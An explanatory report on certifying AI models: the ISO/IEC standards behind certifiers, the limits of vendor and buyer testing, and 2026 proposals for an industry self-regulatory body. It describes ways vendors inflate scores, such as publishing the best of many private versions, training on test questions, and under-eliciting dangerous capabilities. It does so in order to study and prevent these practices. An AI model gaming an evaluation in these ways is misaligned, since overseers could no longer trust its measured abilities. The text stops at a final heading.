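# Third-party certification of AI models: how certifying bodies are organised, what they may see, and who tests what

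## What it means to certify an AI model

Third-party certification of an AI model is a public statement by an outside body, the certifier, that a named model meets a stated standard. The certifier is separate from the vendor, which develops and sells the model, and from the deploying institution, such as a hospital or a bank, which uses it on its own cases. Buyers of other goods have relied on such statements for decades. In the United States, private bodies certify workplace equipment, radio transmitters and energy-saving appliances.

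The idea of certifying AI is still new. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), an international working group reported that experienced certification firms already existed, but buyers showed little demand for AI certificates and nobody knew whether the coming standards would be good enough.

Secrecy makes AI models harder to certify than appliances. Anyone can buy a kettle and take it apart, but vendors of closed models keep the internals private. The certifier also has to keep its test questions from the vendor, who could otherwise train the model to pass them. The public sees the verdict but can't inspect the model or the questions, so it has to trust the certifier.

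### Testing by the vendor, by the buyer and by neither

The usual vocabulary comes from a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020) classifies testing by the tester's relation to the thing being tested. A first-party tester is the provider, such as an AI company testing its own model before release. A second-party tester has a user's interest in the thing, such as a bank that tries a fraud-detection model on old transactions before buying it. A third-party tester is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the thing.

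Whether an assessment is first-, second- or third-party depends on who controls it. A consultant who tests on the vendor's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work, even if the consultant belongs to a separate firm, and a laboratory that a buyer directs is doing second-party work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI developers that give outsiders non-public access can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the public gets to read. An evaluator working on those terms is a third party in a rather weak sense. Government testers are also hard to classify. ISO/IEC list consumer-protection regulators as second parties because they represent users, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* treats government AI institutes as third parties.

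A vendor can also vouch for its own product, which ISO/IEC call a declaration. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that industries generally use declarations where a faulty product would do little harm, where penalties deter false claims, or where someone can remove bad products from the market. A model that reads brain scans does not meet the first condition, because its errors could seriously harm patients.

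### Evaluation, audit, accreditation and licensing

An evaluation measures something about a model, a system or a company. For instance, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems identified in those tests. An evaluation produces a finding, for example that the model completed 40 of 100 hacking tasks. Deciding whether that is a pass or a fail requires a standard.

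An audit starts with claims or requirements set in advance and gathers evidence on whether they hold. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, did something similar when it reviewed a report by the AI company Anthropic on sabotage risk. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit justifies. Certification must end in a public statement, while an audit may end in a long, qualified report, parts of which only the company's board reads.

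ENERGY STAR, a programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency and Department of Energy, is an example of certification. A manufacturer applies voluntarily, an independent certifier confirms that the product meets the efficiency requirements, and the product carries a label. Certificates can also be graded. The LEED scheme for green buildings awards platinum, gold, silver or plain certification. NTIA's *Market Development* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability from a US Commerce Department agency, put both schemes forward as precedents for AI. A label persuades only people who already trust whoever awards it, and *Market Development* warned that a new certification programme struggles to gain legitimacy and credibility.

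Accreditation is approval of the certifier. Schellman Compliance, which certified Anthropic's management of AI, holds accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board (Anthropic, 2025). Accreditation is often optional. ISO, for example, lets certifiers of management systems decide whether to seek it. Carnahan and Phelps note that accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with the standard that governs them, though staff from similar bodies may also assess them.

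A government licence gives permission to do something that is illegal without it. Drug approval works this way, and it became mandatory in the United States only after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. A certificate grants no such permission, and ISO/IEC add that it carries no legal guarantee of its own. However, a government can require a certificate by law. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires certificates for radio transmitters and lets private bodies it approves issue them.

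### A model, a system or an organisation

A certificate can cover the model, the system or the organisation's practices. The model is the trained network. The system is the model plus everything used with it, such as standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, search tools, memory and monitoring. The organisation's practices include who decides on a release, how staff respond to incidents and how the company protects its secrets.

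Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion about a whole system drawn from a sound check of one part. A model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat may still help cause harm inside an agent program that chains many tool calls. Conversely, a model with worrying abilities may be low-risk behind strong controls. A system can also become easier to misuse without any change to the model, for example when the vendor adds a tool or loosens a filter.

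A good result for one system is weak evidence about the company as a whole. Developers run many models at once, including internal research versions and variants for single customers, and an auditor may have seen only the best-behaved ones. A company may also protect its public product well but secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) poorly. Thieves who copied the weights could run the model without any of the filters the auditor approved.

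Certifying an organisation does not certify its models. Anthropic's certificate, announced in January 2025, covers its AI management system under the standard ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic lists the main elements as policies, testing and monitoring, transparency, and assigned responsibilities. Certifiers of management systems check that an organisation has the required procedures and follows them, but they do not set a score that a particular model must reach. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the company, the standard and a date, but no model. Carnahan and Phelps give an everyday example of the same mistake, a safety standard for coffee pots that covers the cord but not the heating element.

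Brundage and colleagues conclude from this that auditors should judge the company as a whole. Their argument is persuasive for anyone who wants to know how much danger a leading AI developer poses. But a hospital choosing a scan-reading model needs to know whether that model reads scans accurately, and a certificate for the vendor's practices would not establish that. Brundage and colleagues themselves want separate assessments of how systems behave in particular high-risk settings.

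### The standards behind a certificate

ISO writes standards but leaves certification to outside bodies. The central standard for a certifier of AI models would be ISO/IEC 17065, *Conformity assessment* (2012), which governs bodies that certify products (including software), processes and services. The certifier may not design, make, distribute or maintain what it certifies, and it may not sell consultancy to its clients.

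Laboratories have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017). It concerns whether a laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires the private bodies that test and certify workplace products to meet both standards and its own rules.

The other two standards concern organisations. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system. OECD's *Information technology* (2026) describes it as meant for organisations that provide or use AI, so a vendor and a hospital could each hold a certificate. The British edition, BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), has the same requirements as the 2023 original. ISO/IEC 42006, published as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), is for the firms that audit against 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements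 to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems.

| Standard | Who has to meet it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | 2012 edition current; ISO/IEC confirmed it in 2024 and have marked it for revision |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | 2017 edition current; ISO/IEC confirmed it in August 2023 |
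| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that provide or use AI | 2023 edition current; Europe and the UK adopted it unchanged in 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Firms that audit and certify against 42001 | First edition, July 2025, current |

The revision of 17065 had reached a final draft by late 2026. DIN's *Conformity assessment* (2026), the German edition of that draft, lists changes that include updated definitions and new requirements on risks and opportunities, but none that are specific to AI.

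None of the four standards contains a pass mark for a model. Under ISO/IEC 17065, that is set by a certification scheme, a set of rules specifying the products covered, the requirements and the methods of checking. A government, a trade association or the certifier itself can own the scheme. For AI models, this is the least finished part of certification. Brundage and colleagues described standards for outside assessment as nascent, if fast-moving, at the end of 2025. The Schwartz Reisman Institute group made the more basic criticism that the AI standards of 2024 covered how organisations make decisions but not whether they should aim for safety, efficiency or profit. The group wanted governments to settle that.

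### One certificate from start to finish

A hypothetical vendor sells a model that marks suspected strokes on brain scans and wants a certificate to show hospitals.

Somebody must first write down what counts as passing. Suppose the standard requires the model to find at least 95 of every 100 strokes in a set of scans, and to raise a false alarm on no more than 10 of every 100 healthy scans. This is a performance standard, which specifies what a product must do but not how it must be built. Carnahan and Phelps recommend such standards because they leave room for innovation, and give the example of a water pipe that must withstand a certain pressure, whatever it is made of. Another advantage for AI is that a certifier can measure performance without learning how the vendor built the model.

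The vendor then applies, naming the exact version. The certifier checks whether it is competent to judge such a product and whether it has a conflict of interest. If it goes ahead, the two sign a legally enforceable agreement. Under that agreement, ISO/IEC 17065 requires the vendor to let the certifier examine documents and records and to give it access to the relevant equipment, premises, staff and subcontractors. In return, the certifier has duties of confidentiality. For the stroke model, the certifier might get only a private connection for submitting scans and reading the answers, or it might also get access to the weights.

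A laboratory then tests the model on scans that the vendor has never seen and for which doctors have already established the right answers, and counts the hits, misses and false alarms. Methods for testing AI models are less settled than those for testing pipes. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors intend. For example, the stroke model could do well on the certifier's scans but poorly on those from an older scanner in a small hospital.

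The laboratory reports its methods and scores. ISO/IEC divide what follows into a review and a decision. In the review, the certifier considers whether the testing was adequate and what the results mean. It then decides whether to grant or refuse the certificate. Because the review is separate from the testing, the reviewer can catch a weak test before a certificate depends on it. The certifier also needs a procedure for complaints and appeals.

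If the model passes, the certifier issues the certificate and lists it in a directory of certified products. The certificate identifies the product, the scheme, and the standard and its publication date. The scans and the vendor's documents can stay confidential. The vendor may advertise the certificate only within its scope, so a brochure implying that the certifier had also tested the model on tumours would breach the agreement.

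After issuing a certificate, the certifier carries out surveillance, repeating some of its checks to keep the certificate valid. Carnahan and Phelps describe how the FCC has certifiers of radio transmitters take samples from suppliers or the market, test them and report every year. A model that runs on the vendor's own computers isn't sold in shops, so the certifier has to establish that the version answering hospitals' requests is the version it tested. The vendor must report modifications without delay, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate. But Brundage and colleagues found that AI companies frequently update their systems without giving outside assessors access to reassess them.

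As of December 2026, few AI models go through anything like this sequence. Much outside testing still relies on the kind of contract Brundage and colleagues described a year earlier, which vendor and evaluator draw up case by case. Regulators and the public rarely see these contracts. Laws that require outside assessment are recent, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's September survey of the United States mostly covered proposals.

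## Why vendors and deploying institutions cannot certify models on their own

Without a certificate, a buyer can read the vendor's test results or run its own tests. The vendor knows the model well and can run any test it likes, but outsiders can't check that it reported the results fairly. A buyer such as a hospital or bank has a strong motive to find the model's errors, since they harm its patients or customers. However, it usually can't see inside the model, and it seldom has the specialists or enough cases for a good test.

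### Why a favourable report from the vendor is weak evidence

Suppose the vendor of the stroke-detection model reports that the model finds 96% of strokes. The hospital does not see how many versions the vendor tried, how many sets of scans it used or which results it left out. The vendor also earns more from a good number than from a bad one. A vendor with an excellent model will therefore publish a favourable report, but a vendor with a mediocre model can often do the same without writing anything false. If the two reports are the same, they don't help the hospital tell the models apart.

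The hospital learns little from a vendor's favourable report, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of the models on sale are good, and favourable reports come from 95% of vendors with good models and 90% of vendors with poor ones. Such a report raises the chance that the model is good from 50% to only 51%. If an independent test passes 95% of good models but only 10% of poor ones, a pass raises that chance from 50% to 90%.

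The economic argument that sellers will reveal their quality anyway works only if buyers can verify what they disclose, as they can with a kettle's power consumption. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) traces the argument to Grossman and Milgrom. Buyers assume the worst of a firm that stays silent, so the firm with the best product discloses its quality. The second-best firm then has to disclose too, or buyers will group it with the rest, and so on down the line. Where buyers can't verify disclosures, the paper argues, AI companies may do better by displaying signs of trustworthiness than by offering information that users can check.

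Publishing more information would not solve the problem. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies have good reasons to keep many safety details confidential, and that experts have to interpret the rest. They add that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) supports the use of model cards, the documents in which vendors describe their models, but concedes that developers have incentives to present their systems favourably, and lists third-party audits among the remedies.

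Vendors want low scores on some tests, such as those that check whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and they can get low scores by not trying very hard to draw the ability out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on such tests with a reporting checklist called STREAM. Developers varied considerably in what they reported. To judge whether the scores came close to a model's real ability, readers may need more detail on how the testers prompted it. Where developers can't publish those details, the paper suggests giving them to an independent third party.

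### Publishing the best of many scores

Selective reporting is hard to document because outsiders rarely see the scores a company leaves out. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that outside researchers have reported lower scores on certain benchmarks than a model's creators did, but such a gap can have several causes.

The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors ask a question and vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models, and a statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that Meta had tested 27 private versions over three months, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on the separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten private versions over the same period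 and the start-up Reka had one. None of these companies had to publish the scores of the versions it dropped.

Every vote can be honest and the published score will still tend to be too high. A measured score is the model's true quality plus some luck, and the standard error is the typical size of the luck. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and that luck affects each one independently and follows the usual bell curve. A version picked in advance is as likely to score too low as too high. The best of the 27 will almost certainly score too high, on average by 2.0 standard errors:

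expected best score ≈ true quality + 2.0 × standard error

The excess grows slowly with the number of versions, from about 0.6 standard errors for two versions to 1.5 for ten and 2.2 for fifty.

Suppose the vendor of the stroke model has 27 equally good versions, each of which really finds 92% of strokes, and tests each on a different set of 300 stroke scans. The standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the best version will typically score about 95% and appear to meet the 95% standard. On a new set of scans, it would probably score around 92%. A certifier avoids this by requiring the vendor to name one version before the test and by recording every attempt.

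Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the leaderboard itself. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers that the copies were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which makes the model and competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

Arena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, disputed much of the paper. It said the error margins of the two copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but on a crowded leaderboard ordinary noise was enough to move a model several places. Arena also put the gain from private testing at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. The paper's simulation is a poor guide to the size of this gain, because the text gives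 about 50 points from 20 versions, the summary gives about 100 points from ten, and both figures depend on the assumed variation between versions.

Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, also objects that part of the winner's lead is real if the versions differ in quality, and that helping a company find its best model is a proper use of a benchmark. The calculation above therefore assumes equal quality. When the versions are unequal, luck adds at most the same 2.0 standard errors to the winning score on average, and often much less.

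The distortion on Chatbot Arena was probably modest, and new votes would correct it over time. Errors in a vendor's in-house test remain uncorrected unless the vendor chooses to repeat it. Certifiers could introduce the same bias, since Arena was already an outside tester and the bias came from letting companies decide which scores the public would see. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently. Arena instead planned that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the company's scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

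A company can also use different models for different tests, which misleads anyone who reads the scores as describing one model. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" in this way.

### Training on the test questions

If a model's training data included the test questions, the model may have memorised the answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen by accident because vendors train general-purpose models on enormous amounts of web text.

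In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for leakage in 31 models, using two collections of mathematics problems, each divided into practice questions for training and test questions for scoring. They measured how much better a model predicted a question's exact wording than a paraphrase of it, then compared that gap for practice and test questions. About half of the models appeared to have trained on the practice questions, which is legitimate but makes comparisons unfair if developers don't disclose it. The evidence of training on test questions was less consistent, though one small model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly continued the text at every point sampled in 25 test problems. Xu and colleagues stress that their measure doesn't imply cheating. It can also miss a model that trained on both kinds of question.

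In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how much contamination raises a score. They trained small models from scratch and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of a 5,000-problem mathematics test into the training text. Models trained with ten copies or fewer scored about as badly as those trained with none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems, or changed only the numbers, scores fell to almost zero. The models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics they could apply to other problems.

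The threshold of 100 copies probably doesn't apply to commercial models. The largest model in the experiment had 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but extra training on fresh text weakened the effect.

Contamination late in training can raise scores with far fewer copies. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes adding three copies of six benchmarks to the fine-tuning data of a seven-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning data is the smaller set of examples that shapes a model after its main training. The model averaged 53% on those benchmarks, against 42% for a model fine-tuned on a similar amount of clean data. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average to 61%, so the contaminated model got more than half of that improvement from about 1%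 as many examples.

Contamination also affects leading commercial models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined a popular test in which models fix bugs in public software projects. OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. The company stopped reporting scores on the test.

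Keeping test questions off the web helps only if the vendor doesn't train on them after getting access. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in late 2024, it advertised a high score on a difficult mathematics test called FrontierMath. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, OpenAI had paid for the creation of the test, had not disclosed this until the announcement, and had agreed only verbally not to train on it. OpenAI may well have kept its word, but readers of the o3 scores couldn't check this.

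None of this shows that most vendors cheat. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared how capable models looked on nine recent benchmarks that developers optimise for and on ten that they don't, and found no statistically significant sign of gaming or strategic reporting. A comparison of 19 benchmarks could miss a modest effect, but the result is evidence against the view that vendors' scores are generally worthless. The case for outside certification rests instead on buyers being unable to tell which vendors reported fairly. They have to discount honest reports along with the others, which hurts vendors with really good models.

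### What a hospital or bank lacks

A deploying institution that distrusts the vendor's figures can run its own tests, usually by sending inputs to the model and reading the outputs. It is unlikely to get more access than that. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that most professional evaluators struggle to obtain the weights of leading models, and that those who succeed tend to have close relationships with the vendor. A hospital buying one licence among thousands has much less bargaining power than a professional evaluator.

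The contract may restrict even these tests. It might cap the number of queries, forbid the hospital from publishing what it finds, or let the vendor change the model without notice. A large bank may get these clauses removed. A small hospital can refuse to sign, but that helps only if another vendor offers better terms.

Some public buyers ask vendors to fill in factsheets about their AI products. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) studied how well these factsheets help local governments vet what they buy. The researchers asked vendors what would make the factsheets worth completing, and suggested badges, preferred listing in a marketplace and faster contract processing. Buyers with enough bargaining power could have made the information a condition of sale.

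Good tests are also hard to write. To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500. It later audited 138 of those that one of its models often failed, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious flaws in 59.4%. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the successor's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. A hospital's IT department is unlikely to vet tests better on its own than OpenAI did.

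A single hospital may also have too few cases to measure a model's accuracy precisely. Suppose a hospital has 100 scans with confirmed strokes and the model finds 95 of them. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%, so the hospital can't tell whether the model meets a 95% standard. If 20 such hospitals gave their scans to one certifier, and the model found 1,900 of the 2,000 strokes, the range would narrow to between 94% and 96%. For a rare type of stroke, a single hospital might have only two or three examples.

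### Eight thousand tests or forty

Suppose 200 institutions each use the same ten models, and vendors update each model four times a year. If every institution tests every update, each runs 40 test campaigns a year, almost one a week, and together they run 8,000. A shared certifier would test each update once and publish the result, so 40 campaigns a year would cover all 200 institutions.

That comparison overstates the savings from using a certifier, because it assumes that one test can serve every institution. In practice each institution would still need to do some validation on its own data. If this local work made up a fifth of every campaign, the certifier would do the other four fifths 40 times, equivalent to 32 full campaigns. The institutions would do their fifth 8,000 times, equivalent to 1,600 full campaigns. The total of 1,632 is still about 80% less than 8,000, but most of the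 remaining work is local.

If a single certifier overlooks a fault, all 200 institutions may rely on the same wrong certificate, whereas one of 200 separate teams might have caught it. But the other institutions benefit only if that team tells them, and it may have little reason to. A hospital that tests thoroughly bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit would go to hospitals that paid nothing. Sharing a certifier spreads the cost, but a certifier that depends on vendors for its fees also has a conflict of interest.

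### How far vendors and large buyers can be relied on

Vendors know their models best, and sometimes they use that knowledge to question their own published scores. OpenAI became suspicious of SWE-bench Verified partly because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden test required a setting that the task description didn't clearly ask for. OpenAI read the model's written reasoning and found that GPT-5.2 had memorized the setting from the software's release notes. An outsider who saw only the final answer would have counted the task as a success. This is a good reason to leave much of the testing to vendors and let certifiers use the results, but vendor testing alone doesn't let outsiders check what a vendor chose to leave out.

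Vendors also have a reason to report scores honestly, because misleading ones can seriously damage their reputation. The Decoder's report on the interview in which LeCun talked about Llama 4 also mentions that Mark Zuckerberg was furious and that many people left Meta's AI division. But Llama 4 was one of the most closely watched models in the world, and LeCun was already leaving Meta when he confirmed the problem. A scan-reading model sold to 40 hospitals attracts far less scrutiny, and doctors may take years to notice that it misses more strokes than advertised.

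The threat of lawsuits probably deters vendors from lying more than it deters them from reporting selectively, because a vendor that publishes only the best of 27 real scores has not made anything up. Lawsuits also come after the harm, and an injured patient may struggle to show that the model was at fault rather than the doctor who relied on it.

Outsiders already test many models without anyone's permission. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 248 sources that evaluated models' social impacts after release, and 211 of them came entirely from third parties. Such evaluations can expose a false claim about a public model. But Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party assessment relies on public information and publicly accessible products. It therefore rarely covers a specialised model that only hospitals can buy.

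The strongest alternative to a certifier is a large buyer. A national health service or a big bank can run thousands of its own cases through the vendor's interface and learn whether the model works well enough for its purposes. That may be better evidence for a purchasing decision than any certificate. But the vendor receives the test questions in readable form, so they could end up in training data. Contracts and promises not to keep logs reduce this risk, though Trask and colleagues point out that the tester still has to trust the vendor to prevent leaks unless the test runs inside a secure enclave. A buyer that reuses the same questions after every update therefore can't be sure that a rising score means a better model. Buyers also have no duty to publish their results, so a small hospital considering the same model may never hear of them.

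## A self-regulatory body run and funded by the industry

AI companies could pay for one body that tests all their most advanced models and enforces rules on every company, instead of leaving each buyer to run its own tests. Several 2026 proposals would set up a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under government supervision. Most are patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms.

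### How FINRA works

FINRA is legally a private nonprofit corporation, but brokerage firms have to join it to trade securities. It has more than 3,000 members. Its $1.3 billion budget comes from industry fees and is almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises it (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*).

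FINRA writes rules that bind every member, on matters such as fraud, record-keeping and the supervision of employees. A major change goes through public comment and needs the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. In April 2026, for example, the SEC opened proceedings on whether to approve new FINRA rules on underwriters' pay, as FINRA's *SEC Requests Comment on Proposal to Facilitate Capital Formation* (2026) reports. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse it.

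FINRA also inspects its members and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, suspend it or permanently bar it from the business. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

The arrangement that the AI proposals copy took almost 50 years to develop. A 1934 law left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, according to Frazier's *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (2026). William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975. Brokers did not generally have to join an SRO until 1983, according to Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026).

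### The proposals of 2026

Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed the idea in April. The argument is that a company that spends longer on testing releases its models later, and may lose customers and investors to rivals that test less. If every company had to follow the same rules, none would lose by testing carefully. Thomas suggested that Congress recognise the Frontier Model Forum, an existing association of leading AI companies, as the self-regulatory body. If a model scored above a threshold on the forum's test of biological risk, the company would have to submit the results of further tests before release. If it released the model without doing so, the forum could suspend the model and fine the company.

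In June, Google published its own version, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", where "frontier" refers to the most advanced models. At first, outside auditors would check once a year whether each company had followed its own published safety framework. Tests of the models against common standards would come later. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, describes the audits as voluntary. Companies could respond to the findings before the auditors finalised their reports, which would go to the regulatory body in confidence. Buyers would learn little from such audits, which would not amount to certification without a public statement.

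On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, went further in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Under his plan, companies would at first volunteer their leading models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. Companies would help develop the early tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret. It could also coordinate a slowdown in AI development if the dangers became serious enough.

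Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called the proposal thoughtful. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, objected that it lacked a clear timetable for making the tests compulsory.

Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House was reviewing the plan. According to Claims Journal's reprint, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), it was still unclear which tests the regulator would require, who would fund it and what the SEC would do.

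Officials circulated a draft executive order for an AI SRO, but it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In mid-September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's proposal, as AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, according to Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026).

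Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the planned name. Such a body would be funded by the industry, as FINRA is, but unlike FINRA it would have voluntary membership and no government supervisor. It could not bind Meta unless Meta chose to join. The White House Accord of 29 September, which Meta did sign, is also voluntary (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

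### Who would have to join

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), from the end of July, contains the most detailed design for a supervised body. Any organisation with a model trained using at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) would have to join. That many operations would take 10,000 chips nearly four months at 10^15 operations a second each. Only a handful of models on the market pass this threshold.

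The number of operations measures how much computing went into a model, not what the model can do. Google considers this measure inadequate and would use it only until experts had developed a test of dangerous abilities. Hassabis would define frontier models by their benchmark scores from the start. Thomas also wants to replace the threshold eventually, but would leave that decision to the government supervisor, because existing members could otherwise choose a definition that suited them.

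The vendor of a model that reads brain scans would probably not have to join, since such models need far less computing than frontier models. If the vendor had built its product on a large general-purpose model, the SRO would have tested that model for dangers such as help with cyberattacks, but not for missed strokes. A hospital would still need other evidence that the product worked. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* makes the broader criticism that, by proposing a special regulator only for frontier models, Google helps decide which harms count as AI problems.

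Foreign developers would have to meet the SRO's rules but could not vote on them. Cloud companies could offer a closed foreign model only if the SRO had certified the version sold in the United States. Foreign models with downloadable weights need a different arrangement, because their developers have little reason to cooperate. Thomas suggests a government register of approved models. An organisation that ran an approved model would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. This could put a legal duty on a bank or hospital that ran such a model itself.

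### The board and the supervisor

Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Member companies would elect the industry governors jointly, which would make it harder for one company to push through rules that favoured it. In April Thomas proposed a seat for every member, but the July design allows this only for a transitional period.

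A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independent ones. Thomas defends this as the most reliable way to find independent people whom the industry respects. But it gives the industry a veto. On a board with seven independent and five industry governors, three industry governors could block any candidate they considered too strict. The supervisor could also veto candidates, but it could not appoint one without the governors' support.

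The government supervisor would approve the rules and budget of the self-regulatory organisation (SRO), decide who must join, and hear appeals. If a rule was missing, the supervisor could ask the SRO to propose one by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the proposal was inadequate.

Thomas drew on two existing arrangements for this power. The SEC can add to or delete FINRA's rules. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has less control over the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the power grid. NERC drafts a standard with industry experts and submits it to FERC, which can approve it or send it back but cannot write its own version. FERC can also order NERC to propose a standard on a given subject, but Thomas notes that it can't impose consequences if the response is poor. If the supervisor's powers were as limited as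 FERC's, AI companies could delay an unwelcome test for years by proposing weak versions of it.

Thomas borrows one part of NERC's structure, a committee of industry experts that can warn NERC's board directly about new risks. Safety officers from the AI companies would form a similar committee.

### Examinations, appeals and money

Examiners would inspect how companies choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Every model a member used, even only internally, would have to pass safety tests. Member companies would lend employees to the committees that draft the rules. Keeping the examiners separate from the technical staff who design the tests would help to prevent one company's employees from inspecting another's models. Borrowed employees might still learn what the tests contained and tell their employers. The secret tests that Hassabis wants would reduce this problem only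 if those employees did not help write them.

If a company disputed a finding, the SRO would first try to agree on a remedy with the company. If they couldn't agree, the SRO would hold a formal hearing. The company could appeal the decision to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor and then to a federal court. The SRO would impose lighter penalties, such as extra tests or stricter monitoring. The supervisor would usually deal with major violations and could suspend a released model or impose a large fine.

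Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets government agencies pay. Congress could in theory create an agency that is funded by the industry and free to set its own pay, but Thomas argues that in practice it gives these advantages only to self-regulatory organisations (SROs).

The money would come from a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. If the SRO employed 300 such engineers and customers spent $300 billion a year on computing, a levy of 0.1% would cover the engineers' pay. Congress would set the minimum and maximum rates.

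Because many customers would share the cost, no AI developer could easily threaten to cut off the SRO's funds. But Google both develops frontier models and rents out computing power, so part of the levy would still come through a company that the SRO examines.

### Capture and FINRA's record

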